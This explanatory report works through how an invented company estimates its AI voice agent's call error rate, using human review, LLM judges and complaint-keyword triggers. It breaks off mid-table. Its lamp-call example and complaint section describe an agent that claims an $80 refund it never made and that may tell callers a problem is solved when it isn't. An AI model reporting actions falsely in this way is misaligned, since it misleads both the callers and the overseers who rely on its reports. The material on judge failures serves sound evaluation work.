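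### How often speech recognition gets it wrong

The standard measure of a transcript's accuracy is the word error rate, which is the number of words the software replaced, left out or inserted, divided by the number of words spoken. Recent figures for telephone speech vary widely. *Automated Survey Collection with LLM-based Conversational Agents* (Kaiyrbekov, Dobbins and Mooney, 2025) reports on 40 survey interviews that an AI phone agent conducted with eight people, who answered as invented characters. The word error rate was 7.7% overall and ranged from 3.2% to 19.7% between individuals. It averaged 6.4% for native English speakers and 9.6% for the others.

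Error rates can be much higher on customer-service recordings. Abdelkhalik (2026), in *How Far Can the Gemma 4 Speech Encoder Go*, measured an error rate of about 19% for each of two systems on a public recording of a Saudi customer-service call. One of the two reached about 38% on deliberately difficult excerpts from real call-centre recordings.

Speech recognition error rates vary widely with accent and language. In *AppTek Call-Center Dialogues*, Beck, Beranek and colleagues (2026) tested 12 openly available recognition models on role-played service calls, recorded over the internet in 14 English accents. The average word error rate was 6.2% for Australian speakers and 7.1% for general American ones, but 14.1% for Scottish and 14.8% for Singaporean speakers. In *Voice of India*, Bhogale, Dhir and colleagues (2026) tested 14 systems on unscripted telephone conversations between recruited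 speakers of 15 Indian languages. The system that did best in most of the languages had an error rate of 5% in Hindi and 24.8% in Maithili. Averaged over four systems, the rate ranged from about 4% in one district to 44% in another.

*A Sociophonetic Analysis of Racial Bias in Commercial ASR Systems* (2025) cites a 2020 test in which five commercial speech recognition systems had average word error rates of 35% for African American speakers and 19% for white speakers. Its own test of four commercial systems still linked particular pronunciation features to errors for African American speakers.

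A company that reviews calls from transcripts will tend to miss the most errors among the callers its agent serves worst. The agent mishears these callers more often, and a misheard word can look normal to a reviewer reading the same transcript.

The words that matter most are often harder to recognise than the rest. For the two agents with a separate recogniser, Popoca Moran and colleagues measured word error rates of 5% to 6%, but about 13% of the amounts were wrong. Bogavelli and colleagues point out that one wrong character in a confirmation code barely changes the word error rate but makes the code useless. Short answers can also be harder to recognise. In the Indian test, Amazon's service had an error rate of 10.5% on utterances longer than five seconds and 18.7% on those under two seconds, which would include most answers of "yes" or "no". If the recogniser misses a complaint keyword,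 theHUMAN call can fail to reach a person.

But most recognition mistakes do no harm. A language model still got 98% of the answers right from the transcripts of the 40 survey interviews. With 33 questions per interview, that leaves about two wrong answers for every three interviews.

Reviewers therefore don't need to check every word, but they should listen to amounts, dates, names and the caller's consent before reading the transcript. Abdelkhalik asked an annotator to correct machine transcripts of 72 difficult call-centre excerpts, many of them chosen because two systems disagreed. The annotator accepted 63 drafts unchanged, 30 from one system and 33 from the other. This was only one person, but it suggests that someone who first reads "fifteen" in a transcript is likely to hear it in the recording. It also casts some doubt on the 7.7% in the survey study, because the researchers made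 their reference transcripts by correcting the machine's.

### The review form

The error rate is a proportion, so the form needs yes-or-no questions. A score of 3 out of 5 for accuracy doesn't say whether the caller got her money. For each "no", the reviewer gives a time in the recording, a log entry or a paragraph of the policy, so that a colleague can check the verdict in a minute or two. The invented company's form has five questions:

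| Question (invented form) | Evidence | Verdict on the lamp call |
|---|---|---|
| Did the agent get every critical detail right? | Audio, then transcript | No: she says "fifty" at 0:48 and the transcript has "fifteen" |
| Did the caller clearly agree before any action that is hard to undo? | Audio, log | Cannot tell: she says "mm-hm" while the agent is still talking |
| Did the agent do everything it claimed to have done? | Audio, log | No: there is no $80 refund |
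| Did the agent describe the company's rules correctly? | Audio, policy | Yes |
| Did the caller get the outcome that the policy calls for? | Log, policy | No: she got $15 instead of $130 |

Two of the questions are based on *MM-tau-p2* (Purwar and Choudhary, 2026), a benchmark for customer-service agents. It scores "critical fields", such as amounts and order numbers, separately because one wrong field can ruin the outcome. It also treats any irreversible action taken without explicit confirmation as a critical failure.

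The last question is about the outcome because a checklist of required steps can fail a good call. Purwar and Choudhary describe a simulated customer who was supposed to ask about exchanging two products and then drop one. In one run he dropped it early, so the agent sensibly didn't look it up, and the automatic check failed the call because the lookup was a listed step.

Reviewers need a "cannot tell" option because they will otherwise guess. Popoca Moran and colleagues checked which amount the agents had understood, and 20 of the 39 replies did not show it. If a call has at least one "cannot tell" answer and no "no" answers, the company should treat it like a call with a missing recording and report the error rate as a range. Reviewers should also have to say what evidence was missing, or they may use the option to avoid difficult calls.

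The reviewer then grades the severity of each error by what would happen to the caller if nobody stepped in. Three grades are enough: a nuisance, a loss the company can make good, and a loss it can't. The grades help the company estimate the average loss per error for the break-even rule, but they don't affect the error rate.

Finally, the reviewer records a cause, which determines who has to fix the problem. Purwar and Choudhary log the text that the agent received, its output and tool calls, and the words it sent to the speech software, so the reviewer can find the first error. If the caller said "fifty" and the agent received "fifteen", the cause is recognition. If the agent received "fifty" and decided on $15, the cause is reasoning. An action that failed, or that the agent claimed but never attempted, like the $80 refund, is an action error. If the agent followed its instructions but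 they gave an outdated limit for carriage, the cause is the policy text. In a speech-to-speech system, the reviewer often can't separate recognition from reasoning, because the model never receives a transcript.

The form has to be short. In *LLM-as-a-Judge for Voice-Agent Evaluation*, Singh, Purwar and Srivastava (2026) had people score 242 voice-agent conversations on twelve measures and compare each conversation with a text version and an ideal version, which took about 24 to 36 minutes per case. At 30 minutes a call, the invented company's reviewers would review only 67 calls a day.

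### Do reviewers agree?

The simplest test is to give some calls to a second reviewer who can't see the first verdict. Double-scoring 20 randomly chosen calls a day would cost the invented company another $100, and after ten days it would have 200 pairs of verdicts:

| Invented example | Second reviewer: error | Second reviewer: no error | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| First reviewer: error | 5 | 3 | 8 |
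| First reviewer: no error | 2 | 190 | 192 |
| Total | 7 | 193 | 200 |

The reviewers agree on 195 of the 200 calls, or 97.5%, which sounds excellent. But a second reviewer who passed every call without listening would have agreed with the first on 96%. Cohen's kappa allows for this by comparing the observed agreement, $p_o$, with the agreement that would arise by chance, $p_e$, if each reviewer found errors at the same rate as before but in unrelated calls:

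$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}.$$

Here $p_e$ is 0.04 × 0.035 + 0.96 × 0.965 ≈ 0.928, so kappa is about 0.65. It would be 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the reviewer who didn't listen. The two reviewers report similar error rates, 4% and 3.5%, but agree on only five of the ten calls that either of them faulted.

Because errors are rare, kappa depends on a handful of calls. If the second reviewer had also faulted one of the three calls that only the first faulted, kappa would have been 0.74. A change in kappa from one fortnight to the next therefore means little.

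Bogavelli and colleagues measured how well two linguists agreed when judging simulated voice-agent calls. On pass-or-fail verdicts, kappa was 0.73 for whether the agent kept to its instructions and the facts it had, and 0.75 for whether it spoke important details correctly. It was only 0.55 for whether the agent moved the conversation along efficiently.

Singh and colleagues had three trained annotators score every conversation. The gap between the highest and lowest annotator averages was 11% of the mean for whether critical details were right, but 77% for whether the agent reached the caller's goal despite a recognition error. In one set of telecom conversations, the three annotators' average counts of the turns the agent took to recover from an error were 1.3, 4.9 and 2.0. Even close averages would be weak evidence of agreement, since reviewers can report similar totals while faulting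 different calls. Still, both studies suggest sticking to questions of fact where possible.

When two reviewers disagree, a third should decide and write down the reason. Singh and colleagues sent conversations with high disagreement to a senior annotator instead of taking a majority vote. This makes sense because the majority may outvote the one reviewer who noticed the missing refund. Any recheck works best if the person rechecking can't see what prompted it. Beck and colleagues used software to flag the most doubtful-looking 10% of their transcribed segments, then sent those back to people without showing them the software's version. About 40% of the flagged segments had minor mistakes, even though professionals had already transcribed and reviewed them.

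In a calibration session, all the reviewers score the same few calls separately and then compare their answers question by question. They should hand in their verdicts before the discussion, or the junior reviewers may follow the senior ones. The session is useful for making the form clearer. For example, if half the reviewers count "mm-hm" as consent, the company needs to write a rule about it and apply it from a stated date.

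### What reviewers' mistakes do to the estimate

Reviewers can agree and still be wrong. Two people who read only the transcript would both pass the lamp call.

If reviewers catch a share *s* of the calls that contain an error and wrongly fault a share *f* of the sound calls, the error rate they report will on average be

$$q = s\,p + f\,(1-p),$$

where *p* is the true rate. Suppose the invented company's reviewers catch 80% of the bad calls and wrongly fault 1% of the sound ones. With a true rate of 3.6%, they report 0.8 × 3.6% + 0.01 × 96.4%, or about 3.8%. If they reviewed all 10,000 calls, they would miss 72 of the 360 bad ones and wrongly fault 96 sound ones. The total looks right although a fifth of the errors are missing and a quarter of the reported ones aren't errors at all.

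The two mistakes nearly cancel only because the true rate happens to be close to 4.8%, where they would cancel exactly. In the separate strata they don't:

| Stratum (invented example) | True error rate | Reported error rate |
|---|---|---|
| Information | 1% | 1.8% |
| Bookings | 4% | 4.2% |
| Refunds | 10% | 8.9% |
| Other | 20% | 16.8% |
| All calls | 3.6% | 3.8% |

The reported rate for information calls is almost twice the true rate, while the reported rates for the worst strata are too low. Neyman allocation based on the reported rates would give information calls 90 of the 200 reviews instead of 75. Changes over time also look smaller than they are. If the true rate doubled to 7.2%, the reported rate would rise only to 6.7%. Reviewing more calls wouldn't help, because reviewers would make the same mistakes in the larger sample.

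Wrongly faulting sound calls distorts the reported error rate more easily than missing errors does, because there are 27 sound calls for every bad one. If the company hired stricter reviewers who caught 95% of the errors but wrongly faulted 3% of the sound calls, the reported rate would rise from 3.8% to 6.3% without any change in the agent. When the team or the form changes, the old and new reviewers should score the same calls for a while.

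Double-checking only the calls that a reviewer has faulted, about eight a day, to save money would make the estimate worse. If the second check removed every false alarm, the reported rate would fall to 2.9%, because false alarms would no longer offset the missed errors. The company also needs to recheck calls that passed, but only about 0.75% of those contain an error, so rechecking 20 a day would turn up roughly one missed error a week.

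A quicker method is to plant calls with known errors in the reviewers' queue and leave them out of the day's estimate. If reviewers truly catch 80% of errors, the catch rate measured from 50 planted calls has a standard error of about 6 percentage points. The company can also plant calls without errors to measure how often reviewers wrongly flag them, then correct its estimate as it would for an imperfect automatic judge. The measured catch rate will probably be too high, however, because the planted errors are ones that somebody has already noticed.

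## How automatic scores are combined with the human sample

A language model acting as an automatic judge can score all 10,000 of the invented company's calls overnight. Some companies, such as Webex, argue that this makes a human-reviewed sample of 200 outdated, but most of them sell the scoring software.

Scoring every call removes sampling error, which is typically about 1.3 percentage points for 200 random calls. But the automatic judge also makes mistakes, and scoring more calls doesn't lower its error rate.

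### Why the judge's count is wrong

Suppose that the invented company's judge catches 80% of the calls with an agent error and clears 95% of the sound ones. On a typical day it produces these verdicts:

| Invented example, per day | Judge faults the call | Judge clears the call | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calls with an agent error | 288 | 72 | 360 |
| Sound calls | 482 | 9,158 | 9,640 |
| Total | 770 | 9,230 | 10,000 |

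The judge flags 7.7% of calls as containing an error, more than twice the true rate of 3.6%. Only 37% of the flagged calls contain one, because sound calls are so common that the 5% it wrongly flags outnumber the 80% of bad calls it catches. The judge is right about 94.5% of calls, while a program that cleared every call without reading it would be right about 96.4%.

If the company knows how often its judge is wrong, it can work backwards to the true rate. The formula for human reviewers' mistakes also applies to a judge, with *q* as the share of calls it faults, *s* as its catch rate and *f* as its false-alarm rate. Solving it for the true rate gives

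$$\hat p = \frac{q-f}{s-f} = \frac{0.077-0.05}{0.80-0.05} = 3.6\%.$$

This is the Rogan–Gladen correction, one of the methods discussed in *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges*. It needs values for *s* and *f*, which the company can only get from calls that both the judge and a person have scored. The judge's count alone isn't enough, because a figure of 7.7% could also come from a perfect judge if 7.7% of the calls were bad, or from a useless one that faulted 7.7% of calls at random.

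The result depends heavily on *f*. If the judge faults 6% of sound calls but the company assumes 5%, the corrected rate comes out at 4.9% instead of 3.6%. A ten-point mistake about *s*, assuming 80% when the judge catches only 70%, moves the result only to 3.1%. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* shows mathematically that, when failures are rare, methods that assume fixed error rates for a judge are most distorted by a wrong value for false alarms.

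One day's human sample is too small to estimate *f* precisely. In a simple random sample of 200 calls, about 193 are sound, and the judge wrongly marks about ten of those as faulty. If the company estimates *s* and *f* from those 200 calls, the corrected rate has a standard error of 2.1 points. The reviewers' own error rate has a standard error of 1.3 points, so the company would do better to use that and ignore the judge. Two weeks of reviews would reduce the corrected rate's standard error to about 0.6 points, provided that the judge's accuracy stayed the same. A new version of the agent could easily change that accuracy, for instance by wording its replies in a way that the judge scores wrongly.

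The study's method estimates the failure rate and the judge's two accuracy rates together, keeping the accuracy rates within ranges that the human labels make plausible. In tests on toxic comments and unsafe chatbot replies, it cut the mean squared error (the average squared distance from the true value) by up to about 9% compared with rival methods. The reduction reached about 30% when the method also grouped cases by the judge's confidence.

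A judge's accuracy usually varies by type of call, so applying one correction to every type can mislead. If 10% of refund calls had errors and the invented judge wrongly faulted 15% of the sound ones, it would fault 21.5% of all refund calls. Correcting that figure with the judge's overall false-positive rate of 5% would give a refund error rate of 22% instead of 10%.

### How far judges agree with people

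Singh and colleagues, who work for the software company Sprinklr, compared judges with people on the 242 telecom and retail conversations mentioned earlier. GPT-4.1 and GPT-5 scored the same conversations as the three human annotators, using the same definitions. The voice agent had no information about the caller in some conversations, a ready-made profile in others, and a profile inferred during the conversation in the rest. The human averages here are those of the first annotator, whom the study used as its baseline:

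| Measure | Telecom: human | GPT-4.1 | GPT-5 | Retail: human | GPT-4.1 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Turn efficiency (ideal turns divided by actual turns) | 0.88 | 0.96 | 0.99 | 0.82 | 0.98 | 0.99 |
| Critical details right | 0.84 | 0.48 | 0.49 | 0.47 | 0.38 | 0.44 |
| Irreversible actions taken only after confirmation | 0.99 | 0.20 | 0.19 | 0.69 | 0.51 | 0.43 |
| Confirmation requested when required | 0.86 | 0.19 | 0.20 | 0.59 | 0.47 | 0.40 |
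| Goal reached despite a recognition error | 0.05 | 0.27 | 0.32 | 0.24 | 0.51 | 0.46 |
| Turns needed to recover from an error | 1.67 | 0.42 | 0.93 | 2.51 | 1.88 | 2.02 |

The judges' scores are close to the annotator's on turn efficiency, which mostly requires counting, but they differ widely on the two safety measures, especially in telecom. A higher safety score means that the agent asked for confirmation more reliably, and the judges gave much lower scores than the annotator did. By Singh and colleagues' own definitions, then, the judges were stricter about safety, although Singh and colleagues conclude that people were. In telecom, all three annotators gave averages between 0.79 and 1.00 for irreversible actions, so the gap didn't come from one lenient annotator.

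Singh and colleagues think the judges had trouble with cases where the agent rightly passed a customer to a person, for example because of a locked SIM card. The judges sometimes credited the agent for this and sometimes penalised it for not finishing the task. If a company's judge had the same problem, the judge's error rate would rise whenever the agent became more careful.

The judges scored the agent higher than the annotator did on whether it reached the caller's goal after mishearing something. In telecom, they also put the average recovery at less than one turn, although a recovery takes at least one turn by definition. The annotators disagreed widely with each other on both measures, so it isn't clear which human score a judge should match.

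Singh and colleagues compare averages, not verdicts on individual conversations, so their study can't supply the *s* and *f* that the Rogan–Gladen correction needs. Across ten measures in retail, they report a correlation of 0.91 between GPT-4.1's averages and the annotator's. Without the count of recovery turns, which is much larger than the other numbers, the published averages give a correlation of about 0.70.

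They suggest a correction factor for each measure to align judge scores with human ones. A simple ratio would be risky for an error rate. In the invented company, the true error rate is 3.6% and the judge reports 7.7%, so the ratio is 0.47. If the true rate doubled to 7.2%, the judge would report 10.4%. Multiplying that by 0.47 would give 4.9%, which misses nearly two thirds of the increase. The Rogan–Gladen correction would give 7.2%, because it subtracts the false alarms before rescaling.

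*Can Decision Models Replace LLMs in Real-World Contact Center Classification and Judging*, from the telephony vendor Dialpad, tested nine "decision models", which are cheaper judges that choose from a fixed list of answers and give a probability for each. On yes-or-no quality questions about real calls, the best of them matched the reference answers 87.5% of the time, compared with 88.1% for the best of thirteen ordinary language models. Errors at this rate add up when a form has several questions. If a judge got each of the invented form's five questions right 88% of the time, and its mistakes were independent, it would get the whole form right on only 53% of calls.

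The smaller decision models did much worse at judging an AI agent's work or the quality of AI-written text. One called Clef had an average agreement of 0.45 with the reference judge, where 1 is perfect, and its smaller version had 0.18. The reference judges were stronger language models, so even high agreement wouldn't show that a decision model agrees with people.

Eight of the nine decision models also rarely chose "none of these", doing so in only 6% to 27% of cases where a caller's request matched none of the listed intents. A judge with this tendency would seldom choose "cannot tell" on a review form, and would give a firm verdict even on the customer's "mm-hm" in the lamp call.

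*Counterfactual Fairness Evaluation of LLM-Based Contact Center Agent Quality Assurance System* tested whether a judge's verdicts change with details that should be irrelevant. Researchers at Observe.AI, another vendor, used 3,000 real call-centre transcripts and changed one kind of detail at a time, such as the human agent's name and pronouns. In one example they give, two otherwise identical conversations received opposite verdicts because one agent had a man's name and the other a woman's.

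The researchers tested 18 language models on 13 kinds of change, which also included the agent's politeness and job title. The verdict flipped in 5.4% to 13.0% of comparisons overall, depending on the model. Information about the agent's past performance caused the highest flip rates, up to 16.4%. Instructions to be fair helped only a little.

These flips matter when only 3.6% of calls contain an error. The company would be wise not to show the judge which version of the agent took a call or how that version scored last week. Otherwise, a poor first day might keep lowering a version's scores.

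### Correcting the judge with the day's reviews

Prediction-powered inference uses the judge's verdicts on all calls together with the human sample, and doesn't require separate estimates of *s* and *f*. Write $J_i$ for the judge's verdict on call *i* and $Y_i$ for the reviewer's, with 1 for an error and 0 for none. If *S* is a simple random sample of *n* of the day's *N* calls, the estimate is

$$\hat p = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}J_i + \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i\in S}(Y_i-J_i).$$

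The estimate is the judge's average over all calls plus the average difference (reviewers minus judge) on the sampled calls. Suppose the judge faults 7.7% of the day's calls. Among the 200 reviewed calls, it faults 18 (9.0%) and the reviewers fault 7 (3.5%). The average difference is −5.5 percentage points, so the estimate is 7.7% − 5.5% = 2.2%.

Over many random draws, this method gives, on average, the rate that reviewers would report if they heard every call. This holds even if the automatic judge is very inaccurate, because the second part subtracts the difference between the judge's scores and the reviewers' scores. If reviewers miss a fifth of the errors, the corrected estimate will leave them out too.

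In the invented company, the method is also less precise than using the reviewers' verdicts alone, with a standard error of 1.6 points compared with 1.3. The judge and a perfect reviewer disagree on 5.5% of calls, while only 3.6% of calls contain an error, so the difference between their verdicts varies more from sample to sample than the error rate does.

The remedy is to give the judge less weight. *Human Evaluation with Automatic Scores* writes the correction with an adjustable coefficient *b*:

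$$\hat p_b = \bar Y_S + b\,(\bar J_{\text{all}}-\bar J_S).$$

Here $\bar Y_S$ is the reviewers' average in the sample, and the bracket is the judge's average for all calls minus its average for the sample. With *b* = 1, the formula is the same as the earlier one, and with *b* = 0 it doesn't use the judge's scores. The best value of *b* for a yes-or-no judge is the error rate among the calls it faults minus the error rate among those it clears. In the invented company that is 37.4% − 0.8%, or about 0.37. The day's estimate becomes 3.5% + 0.37 × (7.7% − 9.0%), or 3.0%, with a standard error of 1.1 points.

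The adjustment makes sense because the sample happened to include disproportionately many judge-faulted calls, which are more likely to be bad. But the company also has to estimate *b*, and a day with seven errors provides very little data for that.

### Sorting the calls by score before the draw

The company can avoid that problem by ensuring that the sample has the right share of judge-faulted calls. It splits the day's calls into two strata, the 770 that the judge faults and the 9,230 that it clears, and samples each in proportion to its size, with 15 reviews from the first and 185 from the second. The standard error is again 1.1 points, and the company doesn't have to estimate a coefficient. Correcting the stratified estimate with the judge's verdicts would change nothing, because all the calls within a stratum have the same verdict.

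Neyman allocation helps much more here than it did with call types. It assigns 63 reviews to the faulted calls and 137 to the cleared ones, which reduces the standard error to 0.84 points. A simple random sample would need about 495 reviews to match that. Reviewers would also find about 25 errors a day instead of seven. Two weeks of ordinary samples would contain about 81 errors among the faulted calls and 20 among the cleared ones, enough to estimate the error rate in each stratum reasonably well.

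The reviewers shouldn't know which stratum a call comes from. If they learn that the judge has faulted it, they may look harder for an error or simply agree, and their scores would no longer be an independent check on the judge.

Most judges can give a score instead of a yes or no, which allows more than two strata. *Human Evaluation with Automatic Scores*, published in October 2026, tested this on data that people had already labelled in full, so the researchers could compare every estimate with the true answer. The data, none of which came from phone calls, were people's preferences between chatbot replies, from three collections, and the answers of 19 question-answering systems.

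In the main tests, each method could use human labels for a quarter of the items. Most of the benefit came from sorting the items into ten groups by score and sampling each group in proportion to its size. Without the score groups, the mean squared error was 7% to 62% higher on the preference data, and almost three times as high for one of the question-answering systems. The benefit disappeared when the researchers shuffled the scores among the items, which shows that it depended on each item having its own score.

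With the ten groups in place, the best possible fixed correction reduced the mean squared error by only another 1.00% to 5.27%. That correction requires coefficients calculated from all the human labels, which a company never has. Corrections with coefficients estimated from the sample often didn't reduce the error any further. Without score groups, estimated corrections had reduced the error on the preference data by 5% to 38%. Sorting and correcting use much of the same information, so a company that has done one gains little by adding the other.

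Unequal allocation was riskier. The researchers gave extra labels to groups where they expected human verdicts to vary, based on the automatic scores alone. Across the 19 systems, the change in mean squared error ranged from a 49.5% reduction to a 71.7% increase. In the worst case, the top group's scores were close to certainty, so the rule cut its quota from 25 labels to five, even though people accepted only 77% of the answers in that group. Exaggerating the judges' confidence made the estimates worse in 26 of 27 tests, while reducing it improved them in 20. The invented company should therefore base its quotas on the errors reviewers have found rather than on the judge's confidence.

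Better estimates for individual systems didn't always lead to better choices between them. With 250 labels per system, the unequal quotas improved the estimates for 13 of the 19 systems, but the true best system ranked first slightly less often, in 97.2% of trials instead of 99.1%. A company choosing between two versions of its agent should therefore look at how precisely a design measures the difference between them.

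Some designs also understated the uncertainty. When the researchers used pilot labels to set the remaining quotas and then averaged all the labels, the usual 95% intervals contained the true value only 75% to 91% of the time. A milder version set quotas halfway between the pilot-based quotas and those based on scores alone. It gave better estimates than the score-based quotas for 17 of the 19 systems, but its intervals still contained the true value only 88.09% to 93.54% of the time.

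Rare errors can cause the same problem even without a pilot. On about a third of days, the invented company's reviewers would find no errors among the 137 cleared calls. The usual formula would then assign that stratum zero variance and give a standard error of about 0.5 points instead of 0.84. The estimate would also be too low, at around 2.9%, because it would leave out the 72 errors that the judge missed. The company can reduce the problem by using the cleared stratum's average over several weeks to calculate the margin.

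The researchers recommend starting with five to ten score groups, proportional sampling and a plain weighted average. For the invented company, with 200 reviews and few errors, five groups would probably be plenty.

Stratifying also keeps the estimate unbiased if the judge gets worse, although the estimate becomes less precise. Suppose an update to the agent introduces an error into 300 of the calls that the judge clears, and the judge still clears them. The judge still reports 7.7%, and the Rogan–Gladen correction with last month's values still gives 3.6%. But the reviewers now find five or six errors a day among the 137 cleared calls instead of one, and the stratified estimate rises on average to the new true rate of 6.6%.

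### How many human reviews a judge can save

*Augmenting Human Evaluation with LLM Judges*, published in May 2026, turns the judge's accuracy into a number of reviews. Its formula starts with $n_0$, the number of randomly drawn reviews that the company would need without a judge. If the judge scores *N* calls, the company needs only *n* reviews for the same precision, where

$$\frac{1}{n_0} = \frac{1}{N}\left[1+\frac{N-n}{n}\,(1-R^2)\right].$$

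$R^2$ is the squared correlation between the human verdict and the prediction made from the judge's score. It is 0 if the judge is useless and 1 if it predicts people's verdicts perfectly. In the paper's example, a judge with an $R^2$ of 0.7 scores 2,000 items, and the evaluator then needs only 65 human reviews to match the precision of 200 reviews without the judge. Scoring more items helps less and less, and the number of reviews can never fall below $n_0(1-R^2)$, where $n_0$ is the number needed without the judge. Here that minimum is 60.

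The hypothetical judge, which catches 80% of errors and passes 95% of error-free calls, has an $R^2$ of only about 0.27. It would let the company replace 200 simple random reviews with about 146 and save $270 a day. If the company used the judge only to measure the error rate, it would have to cost less than 2.7 cents a call to pay for itself.

| Judge (invented example) | $R^2$ | Reviews needed to match 200 |
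|---|---|---|
| Catches 80% of errors, clears 95% of sound calls | 0.27 | 146 |
| Catches 95% of errors, clears 95% of sound calls | 0.37 | 127 |
| Catches 80% of errors, clears 99% of sound calls | 0.59 | 84 |

Cutting false alarms from 5% to 1% saves far more reviews than raising the catch rate from 80% to 95%. A company tuning a judge's instructions for measurement should therefore reduce false alarms first, although it might reasonably raise the catch rate first if it mainly wanted to find bad calls.

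The formula needs an estimate of $R^2$, usually from a pilot, and an optimistic estimate makes the sample too small. If the invented company believed its judge had an $R^2$ of 0.7, it would cut the sample to 61 reviews and get the precision of only 84 reviews. The paper advises planning with a deliberately low value. It also assumes that human verdicts are reliable and deals mainly with single-turn tasks, which are easier to judge than a phone call with several tool actions.

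### Using the judge to find bad calls

Besides helping to measure the error rate, the judge can select calls for people to hear so that they can correct mistakes. Only 37% of the calls it faults contain errors, but that may be good enough for this purpose. The invented company's reviewers would have to hear 8,000 randomly selected calls to find 80% of the day's errors, but they can find the same share by hearing the 770 calls that the judge faults.

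*Reliable AI-Assisted Decisions via Selective Auditing* (Gibbs, Tibshirani and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to combine automatic scores with human review when each AI decision has a confidence score, such as a judge's estimate of the chance that a call is sound. A person reviews every decision below a confidence threshold and a small random share of those above it. The method then adjusts the threshold according to the errors found, to keep the share of errors that escape review near a chosen target, such as 20%.

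An error below the threshold lowers the threshold slightly, because the system already catches errors of that kind. When a spot check finds an error above the threshold, the threshold rises sharply, because that error represents others that nobody checked. With a 2% spot-check rate and a 20% target, an error above the threshold moves it 195 times as far as an error below.

Gibbs and colleagues tested three versions of the method on text and image labelling, where they could compare the AI's answers with reference labels. They also tested it on descriptive labels for interview transcripts, with a stronger language model standing in for the human auditor. The share of escaped errors generally stayed close to the target. This didn't require accurate confidence scores, but better scores reduced the number of reviews further.

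The method has a mathematical guarantee, but the guarantee is weak when errors are rare, and it assumes that the auditor is always right. It is even weaker if the company updates the threshold in large batches. With one batch of 10,000 calls a day and spot checks of 2%, the invented company would have to wait about 38 years for a guarantee that the share of escaped errors was within ten percentage points of the target. This is the worst case, and the method would probably do much better in practice, but the company couldn't promise a regulator that it would.

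By the break-even rule, reviewing all 770 calls that the judge faults saves money, before the cost of the judge, if the company can repair at least two thirds of the errors it finds. Each review costs $5 and has a 37% chance of finding an error that costs $20 on average, so it saves up to $7.48. Reviewing cleared calls as well would cost more than it saves. To find 90% of the errors, reviewers would also have to hear half of the cleared calls, which would cost about $23,000 a day and find 36 more errors, worth $720 in total.

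If the company reviews all 770, it can draw its 200 random reviews from the cleared calls alone. Only those 200 reviews could show what the judge had missed. The standard error of the day's error rate would then fall to about 0.6 points, and reviewers' time would cost $4,850 a day in total.

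## How complaint keywords send a call to a person

The automatic judge checks for errors by the agent, while the complaint trigger is meant to detect unhappy callers. The company has to define a complaint before it can build a trigger or measure how well it works.

### What counts as a complaint

The Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which regulates financial firms in the UK, defines a complaint in its handbook's glossary as "any oral or written expression of dissatisfaction, whether justified or not", about a financial service that a firm provided or failed to provide. The person must also allege that they have suffered, or may suffer, financial loss, material distress or material inconvenience. A caller can meet this definition in one spoken sentence, even if they are wrong about the facts.

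The definition doesn't require the word "complaint". The Australian regulator ASIC explicitly says that a customer need not say "complaint" or "dispute", or put anything in writing, for the firm's duties to begin, according to Bright Law's *ASIC releases final updated requirements for complaints handling*. AdviserVoice's *CPD* (2026), a training article for financial advisers, reduces ASIC's definition to three questions: whether the client has expressed dissatisfaction; whether it is about the firm's advice, service, staff or handling of an earlier issue; and whether the client expects a response, even if only implicitly, or the law requires one.

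*Identifying a complaint*, from Britain's Parliamentary and Health Service Ombudsman (PHSO), gives examples of what people say instead, such as "feedback", "an issue", "a concern" or that they want to "tell you about" something. A keyword list could include all of these, but many callers with an ordinary question also say they have an issue. To identify a complaint, PHSO asks whether the person is clearly dissatisfied, whether somebody needs to look into the matter and whether the person requires a response; someone who only needs an explanation isn't complaining.

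Other organisations define the term more narrowly. HMRC's *CECCG14000*, a page from the UK tax authority's internal manual, counts only dissatisfaction that "is not resolved at initial contact and requires a response". If a voice agent fixes a late refund during the call, there is no complaint to record under HMRC's definition, but there is under the FCA's, which counts a complaint as soon as the caller voices it. The narrower definition is risky for an automated line because an agent can tell a caller that it has solved a problem when it hasn't.

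Mondaq's *When is a complaint a complaint under DISP* describes *Davis v Lloyds*, a lawsuit in which the High Court and then the Court of Appeal had to decide whether a bank's customer had complained about an interest-rate product from 2005. Both held that he had not. Reviewers with ten minutes per call will disagree about such cases, so the company should write down its definition of a complaint before it starts counting. The invented company uses the FCA's wording but replaces the financial service with its own.

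### From speech to a transfer

Keyword triggers for phone calls are older than today's voice agents. *Contact Lens for Amazon Connect launches real-time contact center analytics* (2020), from Amazon's cloud business AWS, announced live alerts for supervisors of human operators, triggered by phrases such as "not happy", "poor quality product" and "cancel my subscription". The supervisor read the alert and decided whether to help the operator or have the call transferred. When a voice agent takes the call, a keyword match can start the transfer automatically.

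Speech recognition sends the caller's words to the trigger in short pieces, usually one for each stretch of speech between pauses. A caller may pause between "I want to speak to" and "a person", so the trigger has to join each new piece to the one before it.

It then normalises the text by converting it to lower case, removing punctuation and fillers such as "um", and reducing related forms to a common one, so that "complained" and "complaining" both match "complain". Without this step, the list would have to contain every form of every word, which makes omissions likely.

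Next, the trigger compares the text with the listed phrases. The invented company's list has four groups, built around "complaint", "refund", "lawyer" and "speak to a person". Only the caller's words should count, because the agent often says "refund" too. AWS's *OnRealTimeCallAnalysisAvailable*, a page of technical documentation, describes a setting that controls whether a phrase is matched against the speech of the customer, the agent or either.

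A rule can also match a word based on which other words are near it. In an AWS example, a pattern matches "card" only if "credit" is not within one word of it. The invented company receives 1,000 refund calls a day, and the word "refund" alone would flag nearly all of them, so the company counts "refund" only when "still", "never" or "waiting" occurs within five words of it.

"No complaints, thanks" should not flag a call. It is safer to list the few harmless expressions, such as "no complaints" and "can't complain", and let every other negated keyword flag the call, than to ignore any keyword that follows "no", "not" or "don't". Many polite people begin a complaint with words like "I don't want to complain, but this is the third time", and the broader rule would miss them.

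AWS's *Build rules for Contact Lens* describes rules that run either during a call or on the finished recording, and a voice agent's operator can likewise choose when a keyword trigger acts. In the invented company, "speak to a person" and "lawyer" lead to a live transfer as soon as the caller finishes the sentence. The other phrases put the call in a queue for an employee to review after it ends. A live transfer helps the caller sooner, but it needs an employee to be available at that moment and can cut off an agent that was about to fix the problem. The queue avoids both drawbacks, but the employee may have to call the customer back.

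Four invented callers show what the trigger gets right and wrong:

| What the caller says (invented) | What the trigger receives | Flagged? | Complaint? |
|---|---|---|---|
| "I want to make a complaint about your courier." | The same words | Yes, on "complaint" | Yes |
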